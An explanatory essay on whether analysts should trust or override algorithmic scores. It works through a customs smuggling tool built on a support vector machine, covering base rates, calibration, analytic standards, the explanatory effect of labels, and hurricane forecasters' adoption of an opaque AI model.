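The cadets and the public rejected correct advice at about the same rate, 44.4% and 45.1%. These figures probably overstate how often people refused advice. Kahn and colleagues say they analysed rounds in which the advice contradicted a participant's first answer, but they report about as many rounds as there were easier rounds with algorithmic advice in total. They may therefore have counted people who kept their answer because the advice agreed with it. They also acknowledge that someone may keep a first answer out of confidence in it, without distrusting the adviser. And the cadets were students, without the long experience that might make an analyst stubborn.

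Rejecting correct output can be disastrous. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### The broken leg

Meehl also supplied the best-known argument for overriding a formula. In his example, an equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but a researcher then learns that the professor has broken a thighbone and is immobile in a hip cast. The equation doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare for anyone to have included them, and the researcher would be absurd to keep believing the 84%. Each such fact is rare, but there are many kinds, so together they may affect a good number of cases.

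Experts can easily persuade themselves that they have found a broken leg. Grove and Meehl use simple arithmetic to show why this matters. Suppose an analyst and a tool each classify the same 100 ships as smuggling or innocent, and they agree on 80. They are equally accurate on those 80, and on each of the other 20 exactly one is right. If the analyst is right about 12 of the 20, she beats the tool by four ships overall. If she does not beat the tool overall, she was right in at most ten of the disagreements.

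Since experts rarely beat formulas in the studies, Grove and Meehl conclude that experts' departures from a formula tend to be mistakes. This is a little too strong for the 64 studies in which experts and formulas did about equally well, because the experts must have been right in about half of their disagreements with the formula. Grove and Meehl also concede that many disagreements don't arise from facts the formula leaves out. An expert may weigh the same facts badly, or weigh them differently from day to day. There could be a few excellent overrides among many poor ones, in which case telling experts never to override might make their predictions worse. Grove and Meehl recommend a high threshold for overriding, but in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this.

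The hip cast meets that threshold because anyone can see it and nobody wearing one goes to the cinema. If customs officers at the previous port emptied the bulk carrier's hold and sealed it, and the seal is intact, the analyst has evidence nearly as strong as the hip cast. If the captain merely sounded relaxed on the radio, her impression is uncertain, and so is its connection to smuggling.

A surprising score is also not enough to justify an analyst's distrust. Frame, Coulthard and colleagues (2024) observe in *Whether to trust* that a model can outperform experts only if it sometimes contradicts them. They cite a breast-cancer model that did better than a team of six radiologists. If the radiologists had tested it against their own expectations, they would have marked it wrong in some of the cases where it was right and they were not.

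### When the tool may already have counted the fact

Many useful facts are less decisive than a hip cast, and the analyst must decide how much they should change the score. Suppose the tool gives another ship a 40% chance of smuggling, and tests show that about 40% of ships with this score are smuggling. The ship's transponder, which broadcasts its position, recently went silent for six hours. The analyst finds a repair logged for those hours and knows from past cases that a logged repair of this kind is ten times as likely for an innocent ship as for a smuggler.

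A 40% chance means odds of 40 to 60. If the tool ignored the repair, the analyst should divide the smuggling side by ten, which gives odds of 4 to 60:

4 ÷ (4 + 60) = 0.0625, or about 6%

But suppose the tool's inputs include repair logs. The 40% then already describes ships with a logged repair, so the analyst should not adjust it. Without the repair, the tool would have given odds of 400 to 60, or about 87%. If she cuts the 40% to 6%, she counts the repair twice.

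The difference could easily determine whether the boarding team searches the ship. If the agency considers a missed smuggler nine times as bad as a wasted search, searching makes sense whenever the chance of smuggling is above 10%, so the team should board at 40% but not at 6%. Even an analyst who is an excellent judge of repair logs may be unable to choose between the two figures, because the answer depends on what went into the tool.

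Grove and Meehl discuss a related problem, known in statistics as the choice of reference class. An insurer can estimate Meehl's chance of dying within a year from the fact that he is a 75-year-old white man. The estimate rises when the insurer takes into account his damaged heart valve, and falls when it also takes into account his daily five-mile walk. Each figure is correct for the group it describes. Similarly, 40% and 6% may both be correct, 40% for all ships that match this one on the data the tool uses and 6% for those among them with a logged repair.

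The tool may already have partly accounted for the fact. It might lack repair logs but use the number of days a ship has spent in a shipyard, which tends to rise when a ship needs repairs. The right figure would then probably lie between 6% and 40%. Or the tool might normally use repair logs but have scored this ship before the log arrived. The ten-to-one ratio should also come from ships that resemble this one in the facts the tool uses, because the ratio for all ships may be different.

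An analyst has a sound reason to hold back when she does not know what the tool has taken into account. She needs a list of the inputs and the time the tool last read them, which the name of the method does not provide.

### Changed conditions, deception and unequal costs

The tool's record comes from past ships, and conditions may have changed since. Suppose a war closes a strait, and honest captains start taking a roundabout route that used to be a sign of smuggling. The tool will go on raising the score of every ship that takes that route. If an analyst can name the input whose meaning has changed, they have a strong case for overriding the tool on those ships, though not necessarily on others.

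Grove and Meehl are unimpressed by vaguer versions of this objection, such as clinicians' frequent complaint that a formula developed elsewhere might not suit their own patients. They reply that a formula much more accurate than clinicians can lose some accuracy and still outperform them, and that a clinician's habits, learned in another hospital, may not suit the new patients either. They make an exception when there is positive reason to think the new group is extremely unlike the old one. They suggest that a clinic in doubt can check predictions against outcomes for a few hundred cases, though a port could do this only for the ships it searches.

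Smugglers can also change conditions on purpose. The patients and students in the older studies mostly had little chance to learn which facts a formula used and change them. A smuggler who learns that transponder silence raises a ship's score can leave the transponder on or log a false repair. If enough smugglers falsify repairs, a logged repair might be only twice as likely for an innocent ship as for a smuggler's. In the example above, if the tool had ignored the repair, the analyst's odds would then be 20 to 60, or a 25% chance that the ship is smuggling, and the boarding team should go after all.

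Deception is usually a better reason to doubt a low score than a high one, because smugglers try to look innocent and innocent captains don't try to look guilty. One exception is a gang that sends out a suspicious-looking decoy to keep the boarding team busy. Smugglers can also study what makes an analyst suspicious, so the possibility of deception isn't by itself a reason to trust her judgement over the tool's.

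Finally, the analyst may accept the score and still decline to act on it. When missing a smuggler is nine times as bad as a wasted search, the agency should search any ship with more than a 10% chance of smuggling. If the two errors were equally bad, it should search only above 50%, and she could fully believe the ship's 40% score and still let it go. A developer who sets the tool's alarm to make as few errors as possible treats the two errors as equally bad, perhaps without meaning to.

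Whether an analyst's reluctance is sound depends on how errors affect the agency, which may differ from how they affect the analyst. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. An analyst who expects more blame for a wasted search than for a missed smuggler has a personal reason to decline flags that the agency would want her to follow.

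### Questions to ask about a refusal

A refusal can be sensible even if the ship turns out to be carrying contraband, and foolish even if the hold is empty, so a manager should judge it by what the analyst could have known at the time. These questions may help:

- Does she know a particular fact about this case, or does the score merely feel wrong? A better tool than her own judgement will sometimes feel wrong.
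- Had the tool already counted that fact? If nobody can tell her, the fault lies with whoever supplied the tool, and she is right to ask before changing the score.
- How sure is she of the fact, and how closely does it bear on smuggling? An intact customs seal justifies a much larger departure from the score than a captain's manner.
- Has anyone tested the tool on ships like this one under present conditions? If not, she has good reason not to rely on it, though she has no evidence yet that it is wrong.
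- If she gave up on the tool because of its mistakes, how did her own method do on the same ships? A refusal is probably costly if she has counted only the tool's errors.
- Could somebody have arranged the evidence, including the evidence she prefers to the score?
- Does she doubt the score, or does she think a search is not worth the cost? If it is the cost, would her chief weigh it in the same way?

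## What naming the method leaves out

When the customs analyst asked about her flag, the developer truthfully answered "support vector machine," which identifies a particular way of turning past cases into a score. But most of what she needs to know lies outside the method, as a worked example shows.

### How a support vector machine learns

*Support Vector Machines* (Golts, 2025), a primer for investors, traces the method to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Corinna Cortes in the 1990s. A developer begins with past cases already sorted into two classes. For the customs tool, these are ships that officers have searched, labeled +1 if the officers found contraband and −1 if they did not. The developer also chooses some facts about each ship, called inputs, and expresses them as numbers. With two inputs, each ship becomes a point on a flat chart.

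The program then looks for a straight line with the smugglers on one side and the clean ships on the other. If one such line exists, many do, because tilting it slightly would still keep the two groups apart. The SVM picks the line farthest from the nearest ships on either side, which leaves the widest empty strip, or margin, between the groups. A wide margin leaves room for new ships that resemble the old ones but don't match them exactly. With three inputs the line becomes a plane, and the same rule works for any number of inputs.

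The formula for a ship's score is:

score = w·x − b

Here x is the ship's inputs, w is a list of weights, one per input, and b is a constant. The product w·x is the sum of each input times its weight. By convention, the nearest ships on the two sides score +1 and −1. The margin is then 2 ÷ |w| wide, where |w| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The margin is therefore widest when |w| is as small as possible while every smuggler still scores at least +1 and every clean ship at most −1.

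Only the ships at the edge of the margin, called support vectors, determine where the line goes. Golts gives an example with three share indexes and three bond indexes, using as inputs how closely each index's returns tracked inflation and economic growth. One share index and one bond index fixed the boundary, and removing the other four from the data would not have moved it.

Real classes usually overlap, so no line separates them perfectly. The developer therefore allows some cases to fall inside the margin or on the wrong side, and sets a penalty for them. A high penalty makes the boundary follow the past cases closely, including their accidents, while a low penalty tolerates more mistakes. One of the 47 indexes that Golts's larger model learned from tracked high-yield corporate bonds. It was labeled "bond", but the finished model put it on the share side of the boundary. An investor might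 find that informative, because these bonds resembled shares on the two chosen inputs, but someone who wanted to know whether they were bonds would call it an error.

### Reading a score

Suppose the customs tool is a linear SVM, the straight-line kind, with two inputs. One, x1, is the number of hours the ship spent with its tracking signal off, and the other, x2, is how far it departed from its usual route. The developer standardises both by subtracting the average for all ships and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much ships vary. A value of 0 is therefore average. Training has produced this formula:

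score = 1.2·x1 + 0.8·x2 − 1.0

If ships are silent for four hours on average, with a standard deviation of four hours, then ten hours of silence gives an x1 of 1.5. Suppose the bulk carrier was silent for ten hours and strayed a little more than most ships, with an x2 of 0.5. Its score is:

(1.2 × 1.5) + (0.8 × 0.5) − 1.0 = 1.8 + 0.4 − 1.0 = 1.2

The ship's score of 1.2 is positive, which puts it on the smuggling side, just beyond the edge of the margin. An average ship scores −1.0, and this ship's silence added 1.8 and its route added 0.4. The tool then converts 1.2 into the 0.79 on the analyst's screen.

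The analyst can use this breakdown to decide what to check. If the ship took its detour to avoid a storm, she can set the route to average, but the score is still 0.8 and the ship stays flagged. If the ship had been silent for six hours instead of ten, x1 would be 0.5 and the score would be zero, right on the boundary. She should therefore focus on finding out whether the ship really was silent for ten hours, and why.

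### How a kernel removes the simple reading

A straight line cannot represent some plausible ideas, such as that silence is suspicious mainly when a ship is also off its usual route. Developers handle these with a kernel, a formula for how similar two cases are. The kernel in effect creates extra inputs from the original ones, such as their squares and products, and the SVM uses these to separate the classes with a flat boundary, which is curved on a chart of the original two inputs. The calculation needs only the similarities, so nobody has to write out the extra inputs. A new ship's score is then a weighted sum of its similarities to the support vectors, in which smugglers raise the score and clean ships lower it.

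Even one product is enough to spoil the simple reading. Suppose the formula were:

score = 0.6·x1 + 0.4·x2 + 1.2·x1·x2 − 1.0

The bulk carrier would score 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.9 − 1.0 = 1.0. The second 0.9 comes from the silence and the detour together. Setting the silence to average would lower the score by 1.8, and setting the route to average would lower it by 1.1. Both reductions include the shared 0.9, so they total 2.9 even though the ship scores only 2.0 above an average ship. The model doesn't determine how to divide the shared amount between the two inputs.

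An analyst could cope with one such term, but the popular Gaussian kernel, in which similarity fades with distance, in effect adds infinitely many. A ship's score then depends on how close the ship is to each support vector, and there may be thousands of them. An extra hour of silence may raise one ship's score and lower another's, so silence has no single weight that an analyst could read off. Post-hoc methods can divide a score among the inputs, but they need a rule for doing so that the model does not supply.

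### What the name conveys

Someone who hears "support vector machine" learns that the boundary belongs to a certain family and was chosen for having the widest margin. They don't learn whether the model is interpretable, because the term covers both the interpretable two-input linear model and an uninterpretable Gaussian one with thousands of support vectors.

They also can't tell how the tool scores an unfamiliar ship. Suppose a ship arrives after 44 hours of silence, when no ship in the training data was silent for more than a day. Its x1 is 10, and if its route matches the bulk carrier's, the linear model gives it a score of 11.4, more than nine times the bulk carrier's. In a Gaussian SVM, the ship would have almost no similarity to any past ship, so its score would fall back towards a constant. A lack of relevant training data may therefore produce an extreme score from the linear model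 or an unremarkable one from the SVM.

The name also applies equally to good and worthless tools. If the developer had labelled the training ships by tossing a coin, the program would still have found a boundary and the result would still be an SVM. Learning the name should therefore barely change how much anyone believes the flag.

Naming the method leaves out the tool's inputs, its error rates, and whether the bulk carrier resembles the ships the tool learned from. It also leaves out other possible explanations for the ship's behaviour and, easily overlooked, the source of the labels. If the developer labelled every unsearched ship as clean, the tool may have learned which ships officers like to search, and it will recommend searching more ships like them.

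### A justification for the bulk carrier

A full justification is a set of claims, each with its own evidence. With invented figures, the one for the bulk carrier might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The ship did what the inputs describe | Its track shows ten hours without a signal, and the same receivers picked up other ships nearby throughout |
| The silence is the main reason for the flag | It added 1.8 to the score and the route added 0.4; after six hours of silence the score would have been zero |
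| The tool learned from sound examples | Officers searched every training ship, so "clean" means that they looked and found nothing |
| Ships with similar scores are smuggling often enough to matter | In a year-long trial, officers searched all 150 ships that scored between 0.75 and 0.85 and found contraband on 27 (18%); they found it on 8 of 400 ships picked at random (2%) |
| That record applies to this ship | The 150 ships included 40 bulk carriers, 7 of them with contraband, and neither the rules on tracking signals nor the main routes have changed since |
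| The obvious innocent explanations fail | The analyst checked for repairs, storms and piracy warnings and found none that cover the ten hours |
| The chance is high enough to justify a search | The agency considers a missed smuggler nine times as bad as a wasted search, so it searches above 10% |

Any of these claims can fail while the others hold. A tool with an excellent record will still produce a bad flag if a broken receiver caused the silence. A ship may really have been silent for ten hours, but the trial's results will mislead the analyst if honest captains have since begun switching off their signals to hide from pirates.

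The analyst can condense the table for her chief by saying that the ship went silent for ten hours without any explanation she could find, and that nearly one in five ships with similar scores carried contraband last year, compared with one in fifty chosen at random. She doesn't need to mention support vector machines. The name belongs in the tool's documentation, where a specialist can use it to look for the method's known weaknesses.

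### What Directive 203 asks for

Intelligence Community Directive 203, the analytic standards that ODNI issued in 2015, already requires American intelligence analysts to give their readers most of what is in the table. The Director of National Intelligence approved the directive again in June 2023. The technical amendments in the current text concern annual training and the official who hears complaints about analysis, and leave the duty to describe sources and methods in place.

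The directive lists factors that can affect a source's quality, including accuracy, completeness, age, possible deception, bias and the technical details of collection. For the ship, these would include gaps in receiver coverage, the dates of the training searches, and the chance that smugglers have learned to leave their signals on. The directive also strongly encourages a short summary of the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole, including which ones matter most to the judgement.

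Analysts should also state any assumption a judgement depends on, such as that last year's trial still applies, and explain what follows if that assumption is wrong. They should say what would change the judgement. For the bulk carrier, this might be a repair record that turns up late.

The directive separates likelihood, meaning how probable an event is, from confidence, meaning how well founded the judgement is, and forbids analysts to express both in the same sentence. A reader could mistake a bare 0.79 for either. As a probability, it would count as "likely". But in the trial, only 18% of ships with similar scores were smuggling, which falls in the 5 to 20% range that the directive calls "very unlikely". The analyst would have to write that the bulk carrier is very unlikely to be smuggling and that officers should search it anyway. This sounds odd, but it follows from how the agency weighs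 missed smugglers against needless searches, and it is much more honest than passing on the 0.79.

The directive does not require analysts to understand a method's internal steps. It covers the method's quality and credibility, which a good test record could do much to establish. It also does not mention machine learning, and the Belfer Center suggests that it may be time to re-examine the directive for that reason. *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, also calls for modernisation and warns that analytic standards can decay into a bureaucratic performance.

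Federal News Network reports that a newer ODNI standard covers how analysts cite public and commercial data, including services that use AI. Readers will find it easier to trace where a claim came from, but a correct citation doesn't show that the tool behind the claim is reliable.

### Why a name can still feel like an explanation

In Molière's last play, a student doctor explains that opium makes people sleep because it contains a "dormitive virtue", and the examiners applaud. *The explanatory effect of a label* (Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) tested whether ordinary people also find such answers satisfying. In each of three experiments, 160 American adults read about somebody's strange behaviour. One character, Randy, took an expensive painting from his office after a colleague jokingly told him to. Some participants read that Randy had a tendency to imitate others and obey commands.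 Others read the same description with the tendency named "Depathapy", an invented word that therefore added no information.

On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the explanation 4.40 with the name and 3.40 without it. In the second experiment, both versions described the tendency as part of a "condition", and participants still rated the explanation higher with the name (4.39) than without it (3.58). In the third, both versions said that the condition caused the tendency, and the name no longer made a significant difference. Giffin and colleagues conclude that people take a name as a sign that some underlying cause exists, so the name adds little once the text mentions a cause.

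The paper's table gives ratings for the third experiment of 4.08 with the method named and 3.74 without, which looks like a smaller version of the same effect. But the paper's statistical tests imply that the second rating should be about 4.3, so the conclusion is probably safer than the table suggests.

The effect seems robust, though its cause is less certain. *The Explanatory Effect of a Label* (2022) reports a replication in which 314 Russian participants also preferred the explanation with the name. But the name did not make them more inclined to believe in a common cause. In a follow-up a week later, people who had seen the invented name often forgot it and wrote "disease" or "kleptomania" instead. The researchers suggest that the name led people to classify the behaviour as an illness and apply what they already knew about illnesses.

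Familiarity also matters. Hemmatian and Sloman found in *Explaining without Information* that people rated explanations as less natural and less comprehensible when the label was not in common use, whether or not the explanation was informative. This may help explain the telephone call about the bulk carrier. "Support vector machine" is an everyday term among developers, so it may sound to them like a complete answer, but to a customs analyst it is closer to an unfamiliar label like "Depathapy". However, none of these experiments used the names of algorithms or tested people who had to defend a decision.

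Someone who reads "support vector machine" can correctly infer that a real procedure produced the score, but knowing this gives them no reason to think the ship is smuggling.

A whole sentence of explanation can be as uninformative as a method's name. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) took the idea for *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* from a well-known experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked to jump the queue at a library photocopier. When the request was small, 60% of people agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if they heard that the person asking was in a rush, and 93% if they heard only that the person had to make copies.

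Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a mock-up of a diet app and asked them to plan meals for their mother, who disliked salad. One group of ten saw no explanations. A second saw empty explanations, such as one saying the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". A third read how the app used those details to calculate calories and nutrients, and saw its level of certainty. Two people in the first group agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the second and all ten in the third. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody in the first group chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

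Eiband and colleagues had groups of only ten people, so they only describe their results. The supposedly empty explanations also had some content. One promised that the recommended meal would give the best result, "since it was calculated by the algorithm", and those who chose the salad may have been responding to that promise. The stakes were also low. In Langer's experiment, the empty reason stopped working when the request was larger, and a day's search of a ship is a large request.

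Still, people who say an explanation satisfied them may have learned nothing from it. Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare real explanations both with empty ones and with none. Ooge, Kato and Verbert, in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, later made this comparison with 37 adolescents on a mathematics website.

### How the model works and why it gave this result

People at work often ask for something more specific than the name of a method. *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) draws on more than 50 interviews and six months of fieldwork at a large American internet company, where one of the researchers worked as a data scientist. One project was for a business that refers car buyers with poor credit to lenders. A data scientist built a neural network to predict which applicants had credit scores above 500, the level at which lenders were likely to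 approve them.

The data scientist showed the business staff slides with the results and the name of the technique, and tried to explain the algorithm. A manager recalled that the formulas soon became overwhelming, and that the staff felt they were being asked only whether they liked the numbers. They wanted to know why the model reached particular decisions. The data scientist could not say and did not think it mattered much. His director offered to explain the type of algorithm, its strengths and weaknesses and how the team had checked it, but not why one customer scored 0.9 and another 0.84. He proposed a trial in real conditions instead, but the staff did not trust the model enough even for that.

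Passi and Jackson distinguish between explaining how a model works in principle and explaining why it gave a specific result. Most of the business staff they met found the first impractical and wanted the second, or at least a sense of how complex the model was. In their account, about 76% of the applicants whom the model placed above 500 really were above it, but the data scientist reached this figure by deleting everyone whose recorded range was 476 to 525. Those were the hardest cases, since the range straddles the threshold. A lender would need to know about the deletion before relying on the model, but neither kind of explanation would reveal it, however complete.

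In another project at the same company, business analysts agreed to a trial of a model that predicted which customers would cancel a service. Only about 30% of the customers it picked did cancel. The analysts received a list of the facts the model weighted most heavily, and the list matched what they already believed. They called the results useful within minutes and did not check any customer accounts in the meeting. The two projects had different purposes and base rates, so the 30% and the 76% are not directly comparable. Still, staff accepted this model even though most of its picks were wrong, and rejected the other despite its being right most of the time. The explanation seems to account for much of the difference.

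A list of influential facts is thus more persuasive than it should be. Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2022), in *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI*, argue that such a list isn't yet an explanation. In their framework, two people explain something by agreeing on which features of a situation matter and why. The reasons come at three levels. A cluster is a group of features that tend to occur together, a belief gives a reason why they do, and a policy justifies the belief and connects it to an action. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, published the framework in a fuller report.

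For the bulk carrier, the features are ten hours of silence and a detour, and the cluster is that smugglers' voyages often combine the two. The belief might be that captains switch off the signal to hide a meeting with another vessel, and the policy is to search ships that appear to have done so. An SVM can supply the features and something like the cluster, but the belief has to come from people who know about smuggling. Baber and colleagues warn that users may mistake a model's correlations for causes.

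Baber and colleagues illustrate the difference between pointing to features and explaining them with a training exercise for intelligence analysts, in which reports describe boxes travelling by yacht and van. Different reports say the boxes contain machine parts, electrical goods or white powder. One analyst can point out these words to another, but the explanation is the belief that all the boxes hold the same thing and that some of the descriptions are lies. The other analyst can then dispute that belief or ask for forensic tests. Baber and colleagues find that few AI systems allow this sort of challenge. For example, a financial trader cannot question the reasoning behind an alert that displays only the features behind it.

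Baber and colleagues propose the framework but do not show that explanations built on it lead to better decisions. The framework also sets a standard that a useful tool might not meet. A combination of facts may predict smuggling for years without anyone knowing why.

### Whether a good record is enough

If the customs tool used a Gaussian kernel, the analyst would lose the second row of her table, which shows how much the silence contributed. The table could still include the other rows, but philosophers disagree about whether they would justify believing the flag.

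Much of their debate starts from Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know every element of it that bears on whether to believe the result. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. By the first definition, the linear tool is opaque to the analyst until the developer sends her the inputs, the weights and the facts about the training data. A simulation with billions of steps may stay opaque to everyone, because no one could survey them all.

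Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. The name "support vector machine" provides a small part of functional transparency. If a fault in the data feed credited the bulk carrier with another ship's silence that morning, the analyst would need a record of the run to discover it, even if she understood the algorithm and had read every line of code.

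In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that researchers can be justified in believing a simulation's results even though some processes will remain opaque, as long as they have grounds for thinking the simulation reliable. They build on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People rely on their eyesight without knowing how the retina works, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked. Durán and Formanek list four grounds for thinking a simulation reliable: tests of the program and of how well it matches the world, checks that the results hold up when assumptions change, a history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts.

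A traditional objection to reliabilism involves a man who has accurate clairvoyance but no reason to think so. His beliefs are reliable, yet he seems unjustified in holding them. The analyst would be in the same position if her tool worked well but nobody had tested it. Durán and Formanek's four grounds help because she can cite them when her chief asks why she trusts the tool. Their argument concerns simulations, though, which usually incorporate a scientific theory of what they simulate. A learned smuggling score has no such theory, so trust in it depends more on tests and past results.

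A harder objection is that a single flag is the output of many processes, including the customs tool, the tool applied to bulk carriers, and the tool applied to bulk carriers in winter by a tired operator. Each may have a different track record, and reliabilism alone does not determine which process counts. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it closely resembles Meehl's puzzle about which group an insurer should place him in.

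Some insight into the model helps with this problem even when the record is good. An analyst who knows that the score depends mainly on silence knows that a change in the rules on tracking signals could make last year's trial irrelevant, and that a change in fuel prices probably would not. Without that knowledge, she could still be justified in recommending a search of the bulk carrier if the trial was sound and recent. But if the port authority told captains next month to switch off their signals in pirate waters, she would have no particular reason to stop trusting the flags until the boarding teams began finding nothing.

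## Testing the indicator and reporting its record

The analyst's strongest evidence for searching the bulk carrier was last year's trial, in which officers searched every ship with a similar score and found contraband on 18% of them. Few tools come with such a record. More often, the developer supplies one accuracy figure from a test it designed itself, and the agency has to work out what that figure would mean in its own port.

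### Setting up the test

The agency must first choose its ground truth, the independently established facts it will check the output against. In customs data, a "smuggler" is a ship on which officers found contraband. A ship that nobody searched has no label, and a ship whose contraband was well hidden may have the wrong one. If officers search some ships at random, the labels for those ships won't depend on anyone's suspicions. The officers should not know the scores, because a team told that a ship scored 0.79 may search it harder.

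The test cases should also be later than the training cases. If a developer shuffles five years of voyages and holds out a fifth for testing, many ships will appear in both parts, and the tool can do well just by recognising ships with past violations. Training on the first four years and testing on the last is closer to how the agency will use the tool. The test should also use the data as it stood when the analyst would have had to decide. Including a repair log that reached the database a week after the ship left would improve the test result, even though the analyst could not have used it.

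Even a careful test by the developer shows only how the indicator performs on the developer's ships. The agency should repeat the test on visits to its own port, with its own receivers and paperwork, before anyone acts on a flag. It can do this by having the tool score arrivals for some months while analysts continue to choose ships by their existing method.

### How 94% becomes 25%

Suppose the agency knows the truth about 10,000 visits, and 200 of the ships were smuggling, a base rate of 2%. The tool catches 80% of the smugglers and wrongly flags 5% of the other ships:

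smugglers flagged = 0.80 × 200 = 160

clean ships flagged = 0.05 × 9,800 = 490

precision = 160 ÷ (160 + 490) ≈ 25%

In the port, three flags in four are false. If the developer tested the same tool on 1,000 smugglers and 1,000 clean ships, it would flag 800 of the smugglers and 50 of the clean ships, for a precision of 800 ÷ 850, or 94%. The tool's error rates are the same in both settings, but clean ships are so much more common in the port that the 5% it wrongly flags outnumber the 80% of smugglers it catches.

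An evenly split test set is a sensible way to learn from a small number of smugglers, as long as the developer reports the catch rate and the false-flag rate. Neither rate depends on the share of smugglers in the test set, so the agency can combine them with its own base rate. Overall accuracy is much less useful, because the tool classifies 94.7% of the 10,000 visits correctly, while a tool that never flagged anything would get 98% right.

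A precision of 25% may be good enough. Random searches would find contraband on 2% of ships, and the agency considers a search worthwhile if the chance of finding contraband is above 10%. But analysts need to know the figure in advance. Even if the tool is working as it should, at least nine of the next ten flagged ships will be clean about a quarter of the time, and an analyst who expected a precision of 94% would reasonably conclude that the tool was broken.

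The totals can also hide large differences between types of ship. These invented figures add up to the same 10,000 visits:

| Type of ship | Visits | Smugglers | Smugglers flagged | Clean ships flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container ships | 6,000 | 100 | 90 | 150 | 38% |
| Bulk carriers | 3,000 | 60 | 50 | 130 | 28% |
| Fishing boats | 1,000 | 40 | 20 | 210 | 9% |

Fishing boats make up a tenth of the visits but produce more than a third of the flags. The tool misses half of the smugglers among them, and its flags on fishing boats fall just short of the agency's 10% threshold. An analyst with this table could follow the flags on container ships and go back to her old methods for fishing boats, but she could not make that distinction from the 25% figure alone.

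### Turning a score into a probability

The 25% is an average over strong and weak flags, and the analyst wants to know about one ship. The bulk carrier's SVM score was 1.2, which her screen showed as 0.79. Suppose the developer had merely squeezed the score into the range from 0 to 1 without comparing the result with what officers found. The agency could do better with Platt scaling, a method that the computer scientist John Platt proposed in 1999. It fits an S-shaped curve to the scores and true outcomes of cases that the tool did not learn from:

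probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

The slope, a, sets how steeply the probability rises with the score, and the offset, b, shifts the curve sideways. If the fit on an evenly split test set gives a slope of 1.5 and an offset of −0.3, the bulk carrier gets:

1.5 × 1.2 − 0.3 = 1.5

1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.5) ≈ 82%

This would be right for a port where half of the ships were smuggling. To correct it, the agency can turn the 82% into odds, which are about 4.5 to 1. The odds that any ship was smuggling were 1 to 1 in the test set, but are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49, in the port. The bulk carrier's odds therefore shrink by a factor of 49:

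4.5 ÷ 49 ≈ 0.09

0.09 ÷ 1.09 ≈ 8%

The corrected estimate of 8% puts the ship just below the threshold for a search, but 18% of similar ships in the trial were smuggling, which is well above it. The two figures disagree partly because both are rough. The 2% base rate came from eight smugglers in 400 random searches, so the true rate could easily be 1% or 4%, which would change the 8% to about 4% or 16%. The trial found 27 smugglers among 150 ships, which is consistent with a true share of about 13% to 25%. The correction also assumes that smugglers and clean ships in the test set scored like those in the port, which nobody has checked. The trial's figure doesn't depend on that assumption, so the agency should use it, search the ship, and refit the curve to its own searches.

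Checking calibration means sorting outputs into bands and seeing whether, for example, about 30% of the cases given 30% turn out to be real. The US National Hurricane Center checks its own forecasters this way. They give each patch of disturbed weather a probability of becoming a tropical cyclone. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compared 664 of the center's Atlantic outlooks from 2025 with what formed. Probabilities for the next two days were generally well calibrated, though slightly too low in the 70–90% range. Those for the next seven days were too low in the 10–30% range, so someone planning around a 20% chance of a storm forming in the next week could allow for a higher one.

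Good calibration alone does not make a tool useful. If 2% of ships were smuggling, a tool that gave every ship a 2% chance would be perfectly calibrated but would not help analysts choose which ones to search.

### Hurricane forecasters and a model they could not explain

The hurricane center is also an unusually well-documented case of experts adopting an opaque model. Traditional hurricane models start from current conditions and solve the equations of the atmosphere. Google DeepMind's model instead learned patterns from past weather. Its training data included 45 years of tropical cyclone records, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). Forecasters could not say why it made a given forecast, and some disliked this. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, says in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026)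 that "we like to know why you're getting the right answer", and that he does not know why the model gets it.

Forecasters used the model anyway. They had been involved early, since Google's engineers worked closely with scientists from the center and from Colorado State University (Michigan Public, 2025). Hogsett explains in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the center and its partners tested AI tools before using any for operational decisions, and that forecasters then used them as guidance alongside their other models. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) dates the first operational use of AI models to late June 2025. In 2026 the center added DeepMind's model to some of its "consensus aids", which blend several models into one forecast.

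The center issues a forecast of each storm's position and strongest winds every six hours. After the season it compares them with its best reconstruction of what the storm did. It applies the same test to the models, using only what forecasters could have had in time, and it compares models only on identical sets of forecasts, so that none looks good by skipping hard storms. In 2025, according to Cangialosi and colleagues, the average errors were as follows. The center's official forecast comes first in each pair and DeepMind's second:

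| Average error in 2025 (official / DeepMind) | 1 day ahead | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic position, nautical miles | 31.1 / 26.4 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 168.5 / 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific position, nautical miles | 27.3 / 27.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 111.9 / 87.3 |
| Atlantic wind speed, knots | 9.3 / 9.4 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 20.4 / 21.9 |
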